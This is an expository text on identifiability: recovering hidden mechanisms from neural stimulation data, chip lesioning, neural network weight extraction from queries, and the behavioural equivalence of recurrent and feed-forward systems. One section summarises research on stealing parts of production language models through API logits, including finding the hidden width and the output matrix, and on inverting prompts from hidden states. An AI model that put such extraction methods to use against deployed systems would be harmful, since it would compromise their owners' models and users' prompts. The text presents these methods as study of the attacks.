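We can see the difference in a simplified version without noise. Both systems have a state that moves a quarter-turn around a circle of radius 1 at each step. In the rotational system, the radius never changes by itself. In the attractor system, any deviation from radius 1 halves at each step. As long as the state stays on the circle, the two systems behave the same way. If an experimenter stimulates the neurons and pushes the state out to radius 2, the rotational system stays at radius 2, while the attractor system moves to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 over the next three steps.

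Random fluctuations would also sometimes push the state off the circle. But an analyst who records only some of the neurons may not know whether the state returned by itself or an input from elsewhere in the brain pushed it back. An experimenter who stimulates at random times can average over such inputs.

### The interventional state-space model

Stimulation data are not enough by themselves, because the analyst also needs a model of what stimulation does. The interventional state-space model of Nejatbakhsh and Wang is

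x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ A·x(t) + B·u(t) + noise.

Here x(t) is the list of latents, A describes how they affect one another, u(t) is the stimulation and B describes which latents it reaches. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The vector m(t) has a 0 for each latent that the stimulation reaches and a 1 for each of the rest. Stimulation therefore replaces a latent's usual causes, like the perfect interventions of Squires and colleagues, while the other latents keep theirs. The recorded activity depends on f(x(t)), where f is an unknown function, plus measurement noise.

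Take two latents and a stimulation u that reaches only the first:

x₁(t+1) = u(t) + noise

x₂(t+1) = a₂₁·x₁(t) + a₂₂·x₂(t) + noise.

Another description of the same system uses the sum z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the difference z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Without stimulation, it fits just as well. With stimulation, z₁ and z₂ both depend on u and on the earlier state. The model does not allow this, because any latent that the stimulation reaches must stop depending on the past. Stimulation therefore rules out this second description and removes the ambiguity that Kalman found.

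Nejatbakhsh and Wang prove that this works in general under three assumptions:

- The measurement noise is of a kind that lets an analyst with unlimited data recover the distribution of the underlying signal.
- The function f is continuous, consists of linear pieces and never gives two states the same signal.
- Roughly speaking, each latent depends on at least one latent from the step before. If a₂₁ and a₂₂ were both 0 in the example, z₁ and z₂ would have no past to lose, and the rival description would survive.

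Under these assumptions, one stimulation pattern separates the latents it reaches from the rest. To separate all of them, the experimenter needs enough patterns that, for every pair of latents, at least one pattern reaches exactly one of the two. The three experiments on eight variables in the previous section satisfy this condition. When it is met, the latents and their dynamics are identifiable up to order, scale and shift, and the experimenter can predict the effects of untried combinations of stimulation.

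The second assumption excludes the kind of non-invertible output map that hid the temperature difference between the two rooms. The theorem does not cover latent variables that affect none of the recorded neurons.

### Results on real stimulation data

Nejatbakhsh and Wang fitted the model to two sets of recordings. In the first, mice performed a short-term memory task while light stimulated groups of neurons, either at the start of the memory period or one or two seconds later. In the second, a 96-electrode array recorded from the prefrontal cortex of resting macaques and delivered small electric currents. Nejatbakhsh and Wang report that their model outperformed an ordinary state-space model on both sets.

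However, the model assumes linear dynamics, and a linear system cannot have two separate resting states, as a neural circuit might when it settles on one of two choices. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, a preprint by Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), replaces A·x(t) with a smooth function and allows f to be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. The latents are still identifiable up to order, scale and shift, but the noise in the dynamics must now be Gaussian, and the state must be able to reach any value under every stimulation pattern. The preprint drops the third assumption but requires that, near at least one state, the dynamics do not merge different states.

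They tested the new version on three simulated theories of how a brain makes a decision, all of which can produce the same recordings. In the first, the state always decays towards one resting point and inputs push it away. In the second, the state adds up evidence along a line. In the third, it settles at one of two resting points. With stimulation data, the linear model recovered the first two theories but merged the third's two resting points into one. The nonlinear model recovered all three.

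Tolle and colleagues then used real data from 14 sessions with one macaque, with 686 ordinary trials and 685 in which the experimenters stimulated one or more of 12 sites. They gave each model only the activity from before the stimulation and had it predict the rest. The nonlinear model predicted activity better than the linear one on stimulation trials, but not on ordinary ones.

A second dataset came from a person with epilepsy whose brain was recorded through 99 implanted contacts and stimulated at 50 sites. Tolle and colleagues left one stimulation site out of the training data. For ten trials at that site, the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was 0.71 for the nonlinear model and 0.37 for the linear one. They present this result only as a proof of concept. They tested one site in one patient, the nearest site in the training data was 3.5 mm away, and their theorem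 does not cover sites that nobody has stimulated.

Good predictions do not prove that a model's latents are right, and nobody knows the true latents in a brain. Tolle and colleagues therefore checked the connection in simulations, where the true latents are known. As they increased the number of stimulations in the training data from none to about 600, the recovered latents went from almost useless to almost perfect. Varying the strength of the pulses helped more than varying their timing. A common measure of fit, which tests how well a model reproduces activity it has already seen, was near its maximum even when the latents were wrong. How well the model predicted activity from the starting state alone was a much better guide to whether the latents were right.

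The theorem also assumes that stimulation makes a latent independent of its past. A small electric current may instead only add to the neurons' existing activity. In simulations, the method still worked when this assumption was violated to some degree, but nobody has yet established how well real stimulation satisfies it.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one by one

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is good for comparing a circuit's wiring with its responses because biologists have mapped the synapses of its whole nervous system. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used 113 worms with genes that made their neurons respond to light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds, they activated one neuron with a brief pulse of light and recorded the others.

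They recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and measured 23,433 pairs (66 per cent of all possible pairs). In 1,310 of these (6 per cent), activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The threshold was strict, and many other pairs met neither the criterion for having a connection nor the criterion for lacking one.

Randi and colleagues simulated the same experiment on the map of synapses to find out what responses the wiring alone would predict. They took the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly. But across all pairs, R², which measures how much of the variation the predictions explained, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have worked better. Many pairs with a direct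 synapse showed no functional connection.

Wrong estimates of strength and sign could have caused the mismatch, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measured responses without adding connections. The agreement improved but remained poor. They then considered signals that do not use synapses, since neurons can release molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons with the right receptors.

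Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for much of this release. The mutants' responses matched the wiring better, though still not well. In 53 pairs of neurons, the first influenced the second in ordinary worms but not in mutants. Stimulating RID, a neuron with only a few weak outgoing synapses, activated three types of neuron that were not expected to respond based on the wiring. Those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

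The lobster simulations showed that many sets of connection strengths can produce the same rhythm. The worm's wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity because it omits the strengths and signs of connections, as well as signals that travel outside synapses. The measured responses to stimulation predicted which neurons are active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring diagram did.

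The atlas does not show which influences are direct. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, stimulating A will activate C even if no synapse connects A to C. For a linear network in a steady state, an analyst could in principle calculate the direct influences from the measured responses. If W holds the direct influences and u is the stimulation, the activity x satisfies x = W·x + u, so x = (I − W)⁻¹·u, where I is the identity matrix. If R is the full table of measured responses, then R = (I − W)⁻¹ and W = I − R⁻¹. But this calculation needs a complete and accurate table. Randi and colleagues measured two-thirds of the pairs, and the same stimulation did not always produce the same response. They think inferring direct connections might require less noisy data.

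The neurons in these worms may also not behave exactly like those in ordinary worms. Researchers immobilized the worms for the recordings, and when free to move, the worms crawled at about a fifth of normal speed or less.

### Removing transistors one at a time

Even complete access to a system does not guarantee a useful explanation of it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. Other researchers had photographed its circuits under a microscope and built a simulation of all 3,510 main transistors that was accurate enough to run video games.

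Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Biologists do something similar when they destroy part of a brain and see which abilities the animal loses.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |

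Disabling any of the other transistors, a little under half of the total, had no effect. Each transistor that mattered for only one game belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that happened to matter for that game and not for the others. The results therefore don't show that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

The experiment reveals little because many different transistors produce the same result. Each transistor is tested on three games with a yes-or-no outcome for each, so only eight combinations are possible, and 1,560 transistors share one of them. Disabling a transistor that helps to add numbers can stop all three games, and so can disabling one that helps to read instructions.

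More recording did not solve the problem. Jonas and Kording knew the state of every transistor at every moment, and their simulation contained the chip's complete wiring, but they lacked a way to get from thousands of transistors to a description in terms of adders, registers and instructions. Some of their analyses picked out real signals, including the chip's clock, but others were misleading. For example, the activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it.

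Jonas and Kording agree that brains are noisier than the chip, work in parallel and evolved rather than being designed. But they argue that the chip should be the easier case because it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. Their argument is a fair challenge to the methods, but results from one chip cannot show how well the methods work on an animal whose parts may be more specialized.

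Another objection is that a video game is a poor test because it uses almost every part of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording accept this, and say their results would have meant more if they had controlled the exact code the chip was running, or had known that processors contain adders and looked for one. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already argued that theory is important, starting from an older joke about biologists who try to understand radios by snipping one transistor out of each.

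An experimenter with a hypothesis about adders could choose much better inputs than Donkey Kong. In binary, 1 + 1 is 01 + 01 = 10, which requires a carry from the rightmost digit to the next, while 1 + 2 is 01 + 10 = 11, which does not. If disabling a transistor makes the chip answer 0 to 1 + 1 but still answer 3 to 1 + 2, she has good evidence that the transistor helps with that carry, and she can predict which other sums will fail.

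An experimenter does not need a separate hypothesis for every part. Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons in a mostly random order, but each time they recorded the responses of many neurons rather than a pass or a fail, and they could compare those responses with predictions from the wiring. When the responses differed from the predictions, they suspected signals outside the synapses and chose the mutant worms to test that idea.

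## Recovering a neural network's weights from its answers

Jonas and Kording started with the chip's complete wiring. Someone studying an artificial neural network may have only its answers, but can sometimes work out nearly all of its weights by choosing the inputs well.

A feed-forward network passes numbers through successive layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result goes to the units in the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Nothing carries over from one input to the next, so there is no starting state to find. The unknown is the mechanism, meaning the number of layers and units and all the weights and biases.

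The fixed function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0, so ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−5) = 0.

### One unit

Two networks each have one input x and one hidden unit. In the first, the hidden unit computes ReLU(3x − 6) and the output layer multiplies the result by 2. In the second, the hidden unit computes ReLU(x − 2) and the output layer multiplies the result by 6. If x is 5, the first network gives 2·9 = 18 and the second gives 6·3 = 18. Both give 0 for every x up to 2 and 6·(x − 2) for every x above 2, so they compute the same function.

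An experimenter who tries only inputs below 2 always gets 0, just as she would with a network whose weights are all zero. An input of 3 gives 6, and an input of 4 gives 12. If she knows that the network has a single ReLU unit, she can work out from these two readings that the line has a slope of 6 and bends at 2.

She cannot tell from the outputs how the factor of 6 is split between the layers. A network of the form a·ReLU(wx + b), with w positive, bends at −b/w and then has slope aw, which gives her two equations for three unknowns. Multiplying w and b by any positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the output unchanged for every input. To find the split, she would have to read the hidden unit itself, which gives 3 in the first network and 1 in the second when x is 3.

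Networks with several units in a layer have another symmetry. We can reorder the units, together with their weights, without changing the output, just as we can rename the states of Moore's machines. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

### A theorem about smooth networks

Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, ask when two networks can compute the same function. Their units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. They sketch a proof that, under certain conditions, the outputs of a network of any depth for all possible inputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight and bias, up to two symmetries.

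The first symmetry is reordering the hidden units within a layer, along with their weights and biases. The second is reversing the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it, which leaves the network's output unchanged because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Scaling is not a symmetry here, because doubling the input to tanh does not double its output.

The conditions are:

- No weight or bias is zero.
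- No two units in the same layer have biases of the same size, ignoring signs.
- If one unit feeds two units in the next layer, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction with a denominator below a certain limit, which depends on the size of the layer.

Random weights would satisfy all three conditions with probability 1, but a network with some connections removed would not. The theorem would be false without conditions. For example, two units with the same bias and the same incoming weights always produce the same value, so their outgoing weights affect the output only through their sum. Outgoing weights of 2 and 3 then have the same effect as 4 and 1, as in the sum box.

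The proof extends the network's function to complex numbers. For real inputs, tanh stays between −1 and 1, but it goes to infinity at evenly spaced points on the imaginary axis. If a first-layer unit computes tanh((wt + b)/2) for an input t, it goes to infinity at points spaced 2π/|w| apart on a vertical line that crosses the real axis at −b/w. The spacing and position of these points determine w and b, except for a shared sign.

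The units in the second layer have infinitely many such points of their own, crowded ever more closely around each of these points. The third layer's points crowd around the second layer's in the same way, so the number of levels of crowding reveals the number of layers. Without the condition on ratios, two rows of points might interleave as the odd and even numbers do, and an analyst could mistake them for one row.

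A tanh network computes an analytic function, whose exact values on any interval of the real line determine its values everywhere else, including at imaginary inputs, which nobody can feed into a black box.

### A finite number of inputs

An experimenter cannot try every input, because even a short stretch of the real line contains infinitely many. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a finite number can be enough if she knows the network's architecture. If a tanh network has q weights and biases, its outputs on almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs determine its whole function, just as two points determine a straight line.

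The theorem assumes that she can read the outputs exactly. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

tanh(1000x − 410) − tanh(1000x − 490).

The network's output is close to 2 for most inputs between 0.41 and 0.49, but within five billionths of 0 at every multiple of 0.1. An experimenter who tried only those multiples and read the outputs to eight decimal places would see only zeros.

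With ReLU units, even exact readings are not enough. The function

ReLU(x − 0.41) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.49)

rises to 0.04 at x = 0.45, returns to 0 at 0.49 and stays there. It is exactly 0 at every tenth. For any finite set of inputs, we can fit a narrower bump of this kind between two of them, so Sarangi and colleagues conclude that no finite set identifies every ReLU network. Choosing each input in light of the previous answers does not help if all the answers are 0. The bump plays the same role as the impostor in Moore's proof.

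Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for ReLU networks whose weights stay within fixed limits. If the experimenter draws enough inputs at random, any network that matches all the answers will probably give answers close to the true network's, on average over inputs drawn the same way. For a given number of layers, the number of inputs she needs grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. She could still miss a narrow bump, because it hardly changes the average difference.

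### Following the bends

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) presents a method for recovering ReLU networks layer by layer. A ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off.

Suppose the network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂). The first unit switches on along the line x₁ = 0. Suppose a second-layer unit computes ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 2). When x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, h₁ is 0, so this unit switches on along the horizontal line x₂ = 1. When both inputs are positive, it switches on along x₁ + 2x₂ = 2, which has slope −½. This boundary therefore bends at x₁ = 0, and the new slope shows that the weight on h₁ is half the weight on h₂.

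The method has four steps:

1. Try inputs along a long straight line. Wherever the output's slope differs between two neighbouring stretches, try more inputs there until the position of the crease is clear.
2. Try short lines around that point to find the direction of the crease.
3. Check whether the crease continues in the same direction far away. If it does, it belongs to a unit in the first layer, and its equation gives that unit's weights and bias up to scale and sign.
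4. Follow the remaining creases until they cross those of the first layer. The amount by which they bend gives the weights of the second layer and settles the missing signs. Repeat for later layers.

Rolnick and Körding prove that this works for almost all networks in which the creases of every two connected units cross. They tested it on networks that had random weights, had memorized 1,000 random points, or had been trained to recognize handwritten digits from 784 pixels. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks whose first layer had ten units. The recovered weights were extremely accurate, and the number of inputs needed to recover the first layer grew in proportion to its number of units. Adding noise to the outputs makes the method fail.

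A small fraction of the second-layer weights sometimes remained unknown, and some of these are impossible to recover from the network's outputs. If a second-layer unit is off whenever a given first-layer unit is on, a small change to the weight between them never affects the output.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a region of identifiable weight settings, where the network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases. Each of the two hidden units can be rescaled without changing the function, so the function can vary in only seven independent ways.

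They also find regions where the weights are not identifiable even though the network has no redundant units. Reducing a ReLU network to its smallest form can therefore leave more undetermined than the order and scaling of its units, whereas in Moore's theory, reducing a strongly connected machine leaves only the names of its states undetermined.

### Which inputs to choose

In practice, the choice of inputs can determine whether recovery succeeds. In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025), Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues trained larger networks to imitate an unknown one, then merged hidden units that had become copies of each other. Earlier work had recovered networks with up to 256 units in a single hidden layer. Beiser and colleagues tried a network with 512 units and about 407,000 weights and biases, trained to recognize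 handwritten digits.

The table gives the distance between the hidden units' true and recovered weights, where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are at right angles.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 60,000 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Training images and rotated copies | 180,000 | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| Training images and copies with one-sided noise | 180,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000003 |

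With the training images alone, the imitators reproduced the answers closely but had the wrong weights. The imitators' errors were tens of thousands of times larger when Beiser and colleagues gave them pictures of clothing instead. A close match on familiar inputs was therefore poor evidence that the weights were right.

Adding random noise to the images helped only if the noise was one-sided. A unit adds up 784 weighted pixels, so noise that is equally likely to brighten or darken each pixel mostly cancels out. The successful version brightened every pixel by a random amount in one set of copies and darkened every pixel in another. This varied the units' totals enough to reveal the curved part of each unit's response. Control engineers also have to choose inputs that vary enough to reveal a plant's mechanism.

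An observer who can also read every hidden unit needs far fewer inputs. She knows what goes into each layer and what comes out, so she can find that layer's weights by solving linear equations. The units are also no longer interchangeable. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for almost all tanh networks, she needs one more input than the widest layer has units, where the input layer counts as a layer. For a tanh network of the size that Beiser and colleagues studied, this means 785 inputs, compared with about 814,000 under the general theorem.

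Researchers have begun to extend these results to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text. A transformer usually has several attention units, called heads, working side by side. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that chosen inputs can identify the heads in a layer, though not their order, if each head works on a separate set of directions in the input. For a single head, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) notes that a number of inputs proportional to the square of the input's dimension is enough. Real transformers stack many such layers with other components between them, so these theorems do not show that anyone could recover a whole language model.

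### What a language model's scores reveal

A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. If h is the list of numbers in the last hidden layer, the scores are

z = W·h,

where the output matrix W has one row for each token. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens while h has only a few thousand entries. The scores therefore cannot vary freely.

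Suppose h has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, with scores h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. One prompt gives scores of (1, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1). Every other list of scores is a combination of these two. For example, (2, 3, 5) is twice the first plus three times the second. An observer who knows nothing about h can therefore find the width of the last hidden layer by counting the independent lists. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) show in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the same restriction applies when a model returns probabilities instead of scores.

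In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this count on six models whose widths they knew. For five of them, including one with a width of 8,192, it was correct or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, the count was 757, and they found that the model's hidden states vary in only 757 dimensions.

The scores also reveal W, but only up to an invertible matrix. If G is any invertible matrix with as many rows as h has entries, then

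W·h = (W·G)·(G⁻¹·h).

A model with output matrix W·G and hidden state G⁻¹·h gives the same scores for every prompt as one with W and h. In the small example, the last hidden layer might hold either h₁ and h₂ or their sum and difference. The two heated rooms had the same ambiguity, since Kalman's change of coordinates describes them with different internal states but the same outputs.

Most models narrow the ambiguity by rescaling the last hidden state to a fixed length, apart from adjustments that an analyst can treat as part of the output layer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain that the hidden states then lie on a sphere, which W turns into a many-dimensional ellipse. In principle, its shape determines W up to a rotation. They fitted the ellipse for a model with a width of 64, but the computing time grows with the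 sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would take almost 70 billion times as long.

The scores reveal less about earlier layers. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a small network with a hidden state of 64 numbers and inputs that varied in only 8 directions. In one earlier weight matrix, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom could change without affecting any output, because they acted only on directions the inputs never used. Adding two units whose effects cancelled also left every output unchanged, so the outputs did not determine even the number of units in that layer.

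### From hidden state back to prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always produce different hidden states. Despite its title, the paper does not contradict these limits, because it assumes that the weights are fixed and known and aims to recover the prompt.

| Map | What the observer has | What she wants | Can she recover it? |
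|---|---|---|---|
| Weights to function | Outputs for all inputs | The weights | At best up to symmetries |
| Output matrix and hidden states to scores | Scores for many prompts | The output matrix | Only up to an invertible matrix |
| Prompt to hidden state | The weights and the hidden state | The prompt | Yes, with probability 1 in exact arithmetic |

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that many components of a transformer are non-invertible over all possible vectors. But prompts are made of whole tokens, so a component can give the same output for some different vectors and still give different outputs for any two different prompts.

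We can see why with a weighted version of the sum box that displays w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If x₁ and x₂ can be any real numbers, infinitely many pairs give the same reading. If they must be whole numbers, the pairs (2, 3) and (4, 1) give the same reading only if 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 4w₁ + w₂, which means w₁ = w₂. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being equal. Any other two pairs of whole numbers would also require the weights to satisfy an exact equation, which again has zero probability.

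Nikolaou and colleagues extend this argument to transformers. They assume smooth components, random starting weights, and a limited vocabulary and prompt length. Under these assumptions, they prove that different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token with probability 1, and that this remains true after a finite number of ordinary training steps. The result fails if someone deliberately gives two tokens the same internal representation.

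To check this, they compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no two prompts with the same state. They also recovered prompts exactly, using the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. Their method tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then moves to the second token. It recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. Recovering a prompt from the last hidden state alone should be possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for future work.

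The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can take at most 2^65,536 values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more prompts than that at lengths above about 3,900 tokens, so some of these prompts must share a last hidden state. Coarser rounding makes such collisions easier to find. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found none among its prompts at full precision or with hidden values rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits.

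Someone who sees only the model's next word can infer much less about the prompt than someone who sees the hidden state, because a great many prompts lead to the same word.

### After the weights are known

An experimenter who has recovered every weight exactly can calculate the network's output for any input. She can also set any unit to any value and see the effect. For 6·ReLU(x − 2), she can also tell from the weights how the network works. The output is 0 until x reaches 2, then rises by 6 each time x increases by 1.

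Knowing the 407,000 weights of the digit network does not explain how it computes its answers, so two researchers can agree on every weight and still disagree about the computation. A researcher who has the weights is in the same position as Jonas and Kording with their simulated chip.

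## Two networks with the same behaviour and different internal organisation

The theorems about recovering weights assume that the experimenter knows what kind of network she is studying. If she doesn't, the system may contain a different kind of mechanism from the one she assumes and still give the same output for every input she can choose.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers have listed every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's remarks are sensible. The list is finite because English has finitely many words. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with A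 and types its second sentence, B. When she replies with C, it finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence, and so on. Block suggests that the programmers might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give.

According to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from human minds. The argument extends beyond typed conversation to any robot whose senses can register only finitely many patterns, because programmers could in principle list every sequence of patterns it might meet in a given time.

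Ben-Yami (2005) disputes the argument in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

Block's machine resembles the impostor in Moore's proof. For a test of any fixed length, some lookup table can pass, but every table eventually runs out of entries. A judge who keeps typing after the hour is up will expose the machine, provided she knows she has to go on that long.

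### Unfolding a loop

The drinks machine contains a loop, because its present count helps to determine its next count. For a fixed number of steps, a network without a loop can do the same job. Suppose the count starts at 0, a coin may or may not go in at each of three steps, and we want to know whether the final count is 1. One unit registers whether a coin went in at the first step. A second unit combines that result with the second step's input, and a third combines the second unit's result with the third step's input. Each unit works once and passes its result forward, so the network needs one unit for each step.

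Unlike the feed-forward networks in the previous section, a recurrent network contains loops. Unfolding replaces a loop with a series of copies. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses unfolding to criticize two theories of consciousness. According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the brain's visual areas is unconscious, and consciousness begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory equates the level of consciousness with a quantity called φ (phi), which is zero in every feed-forward network.

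Researchers test such theories with experiments such as visual masking, in which they briefly show an arrow, follow it with another shape that can hide it, and ask whether the participant saw it. Doerig and colleagues treat the images as inputs and the answers as outputs. For any recurrent network that gives the answers people give, there is a feed-forward network that gives them too, although it often needs many more neurons. Their argument has four premises:

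- Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements based on people's reports.
- Every recurrent system has feed-forward twins with the same input-output function, and every feed-forward system has recurrent ones.
- No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output function unless it measures their internal workings.
- Scientists cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

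They conclude that theories of this kind are "either false or outside the realm of science". The theories are false if the feed-forward twin is conscious, and if their supporters insist that it is not, no experiment can show whether the supporters are right.

Integrated information theorists had already accepted that networks with the same behaviour can differ in their internal organisation. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014) includes a feed-forward "zombie" that matches a recurrent system's behaviour for at least four time steps. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three networks that each open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. They go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but their units affect one another in different ways, so the theory implies that they are not equivalent in experience.

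### Four noisy units

The preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example with two systems, each made of four units that are either on or off.

In the first network, which is recurrent, each unit receives signals from the other three. The rule is that a unit turns on if an odd number of the others are on and turns off otherwise, and each unit follows it with probability 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the unit. The second network is a feed-forward chain in which the first unit is on or off with equal probability and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697. In both networks, the experimenter sets unit 1 as the input. Two steps later, she reads the output from unit 1 of the recurrent network or unit 3 of the chain.

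Without noise, the recurrent network's output would equal its input. Unit 1 at the second step depends on units 2, 3 and 4 at the first step, and each of these depends on the other three units at the start. Unit 1's starting state is counted three times, while the starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 are counted twice each and cancel.

To include the noise, we define the fidelity of a unit that is right with probability p as 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect unit and 0 for a coin. Independent chances of error combine by multiplying fidelities. For the recurrent network this gives

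0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155,

so the output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8 per cent. A signal in the chain passes through two copying steps, each with a fidelity of 0.394. Since 0.394² is also 0.155, the output again matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time. This is true whatever the starting states of the other units.

The two systems have different values of φ. To find φ, we look for the least damaging way to cut a system into parts, replace the severed signals with noise, and measure how much less the system then constrains its own past and next states. In the recurrent network, this cut removes the three connections into the weakest unit, which becomes a fair coin. Before the cut, all four units are right together with probability 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.85 = 0.44. The loss is

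φ = 0.44 × log₂(0.78/0.5) = 0.28 bits.

In the chain, unit 1 has no inputs. Cutting every connection into it changes nothing, so φ is 0.

The outputs match only after two steps. If the experimenter reads unit 1 of the recurrent network and unit 2 of the chain after one step, their probabilities differ by up to 48 percentage points. But for any recurrent network of n such units and any delay of T steps, He and colleagues construct a feed-forward network of n(T + 1) units that matches it at that delay. For four units and 100 steps, the feed-forward network has 404 units. *Time consciousness* (2021) argues that this division of time into separate moments is central to the controversy over unfolding.

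### How much evidence a trial gives

Suppose an experimenter wants to establish that φ is above 0. The chain is one of the mechanisms for which this is false. To measure how strongly an outcome favours one mechanism over another, we divide its probability under the first by its probability under the second and take the logarithm. When the first mechanism is true, the average of this logarithm over many trials is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

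He and colleagues use KL to define an information distance, D*:

D*(θ) = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each action a is something the experimenter can do, such as setting certain units and recording others. Pₐ gives the probabilities of the action's outcomes, and wₐ is the share of trials she gives it. D* is therefore the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, when she divides her trials among the actions in the best way.

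If she wants at most a 5 per cent chance of asserting a false claim, she needs on average at least ln(20)/D* trials, or about 3/D*. That minimum is about 30 trials when D* is 0.1 and about 3,000 when D* is 0.001.

When the experimenter can only set the input and read the output two steps later, D* is 0. Whatever rule she uses to interpret the results, she will conclude that φ is above 0 equally often for the chain and the recurrent network. If she wrongly concludes this about the chain at most 5 per cent of the time, she will also detect that φ is above 0 in the network at most 5 per cent of the time, however many trials she runs.

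### Recording one unit

The experimenter can distinguish the two networks by recording unit 2 after one step. In the chain, unit 2 tends to copy unit 1. In the recurrent network, it also depends on units 3 and 4, and if those two start in different states, unit 2 tends to do the opposite of unit 1. If unit 1 starts on and units 3 and 4 differ, unit 2 turns on 20 per cent of the time in the recurrent network and 70 per cent of the time in the chain. For the recording, He and colleagues assume a sensor that misreads one trial in ten, which changes these figures to 26 and 66 per cent.

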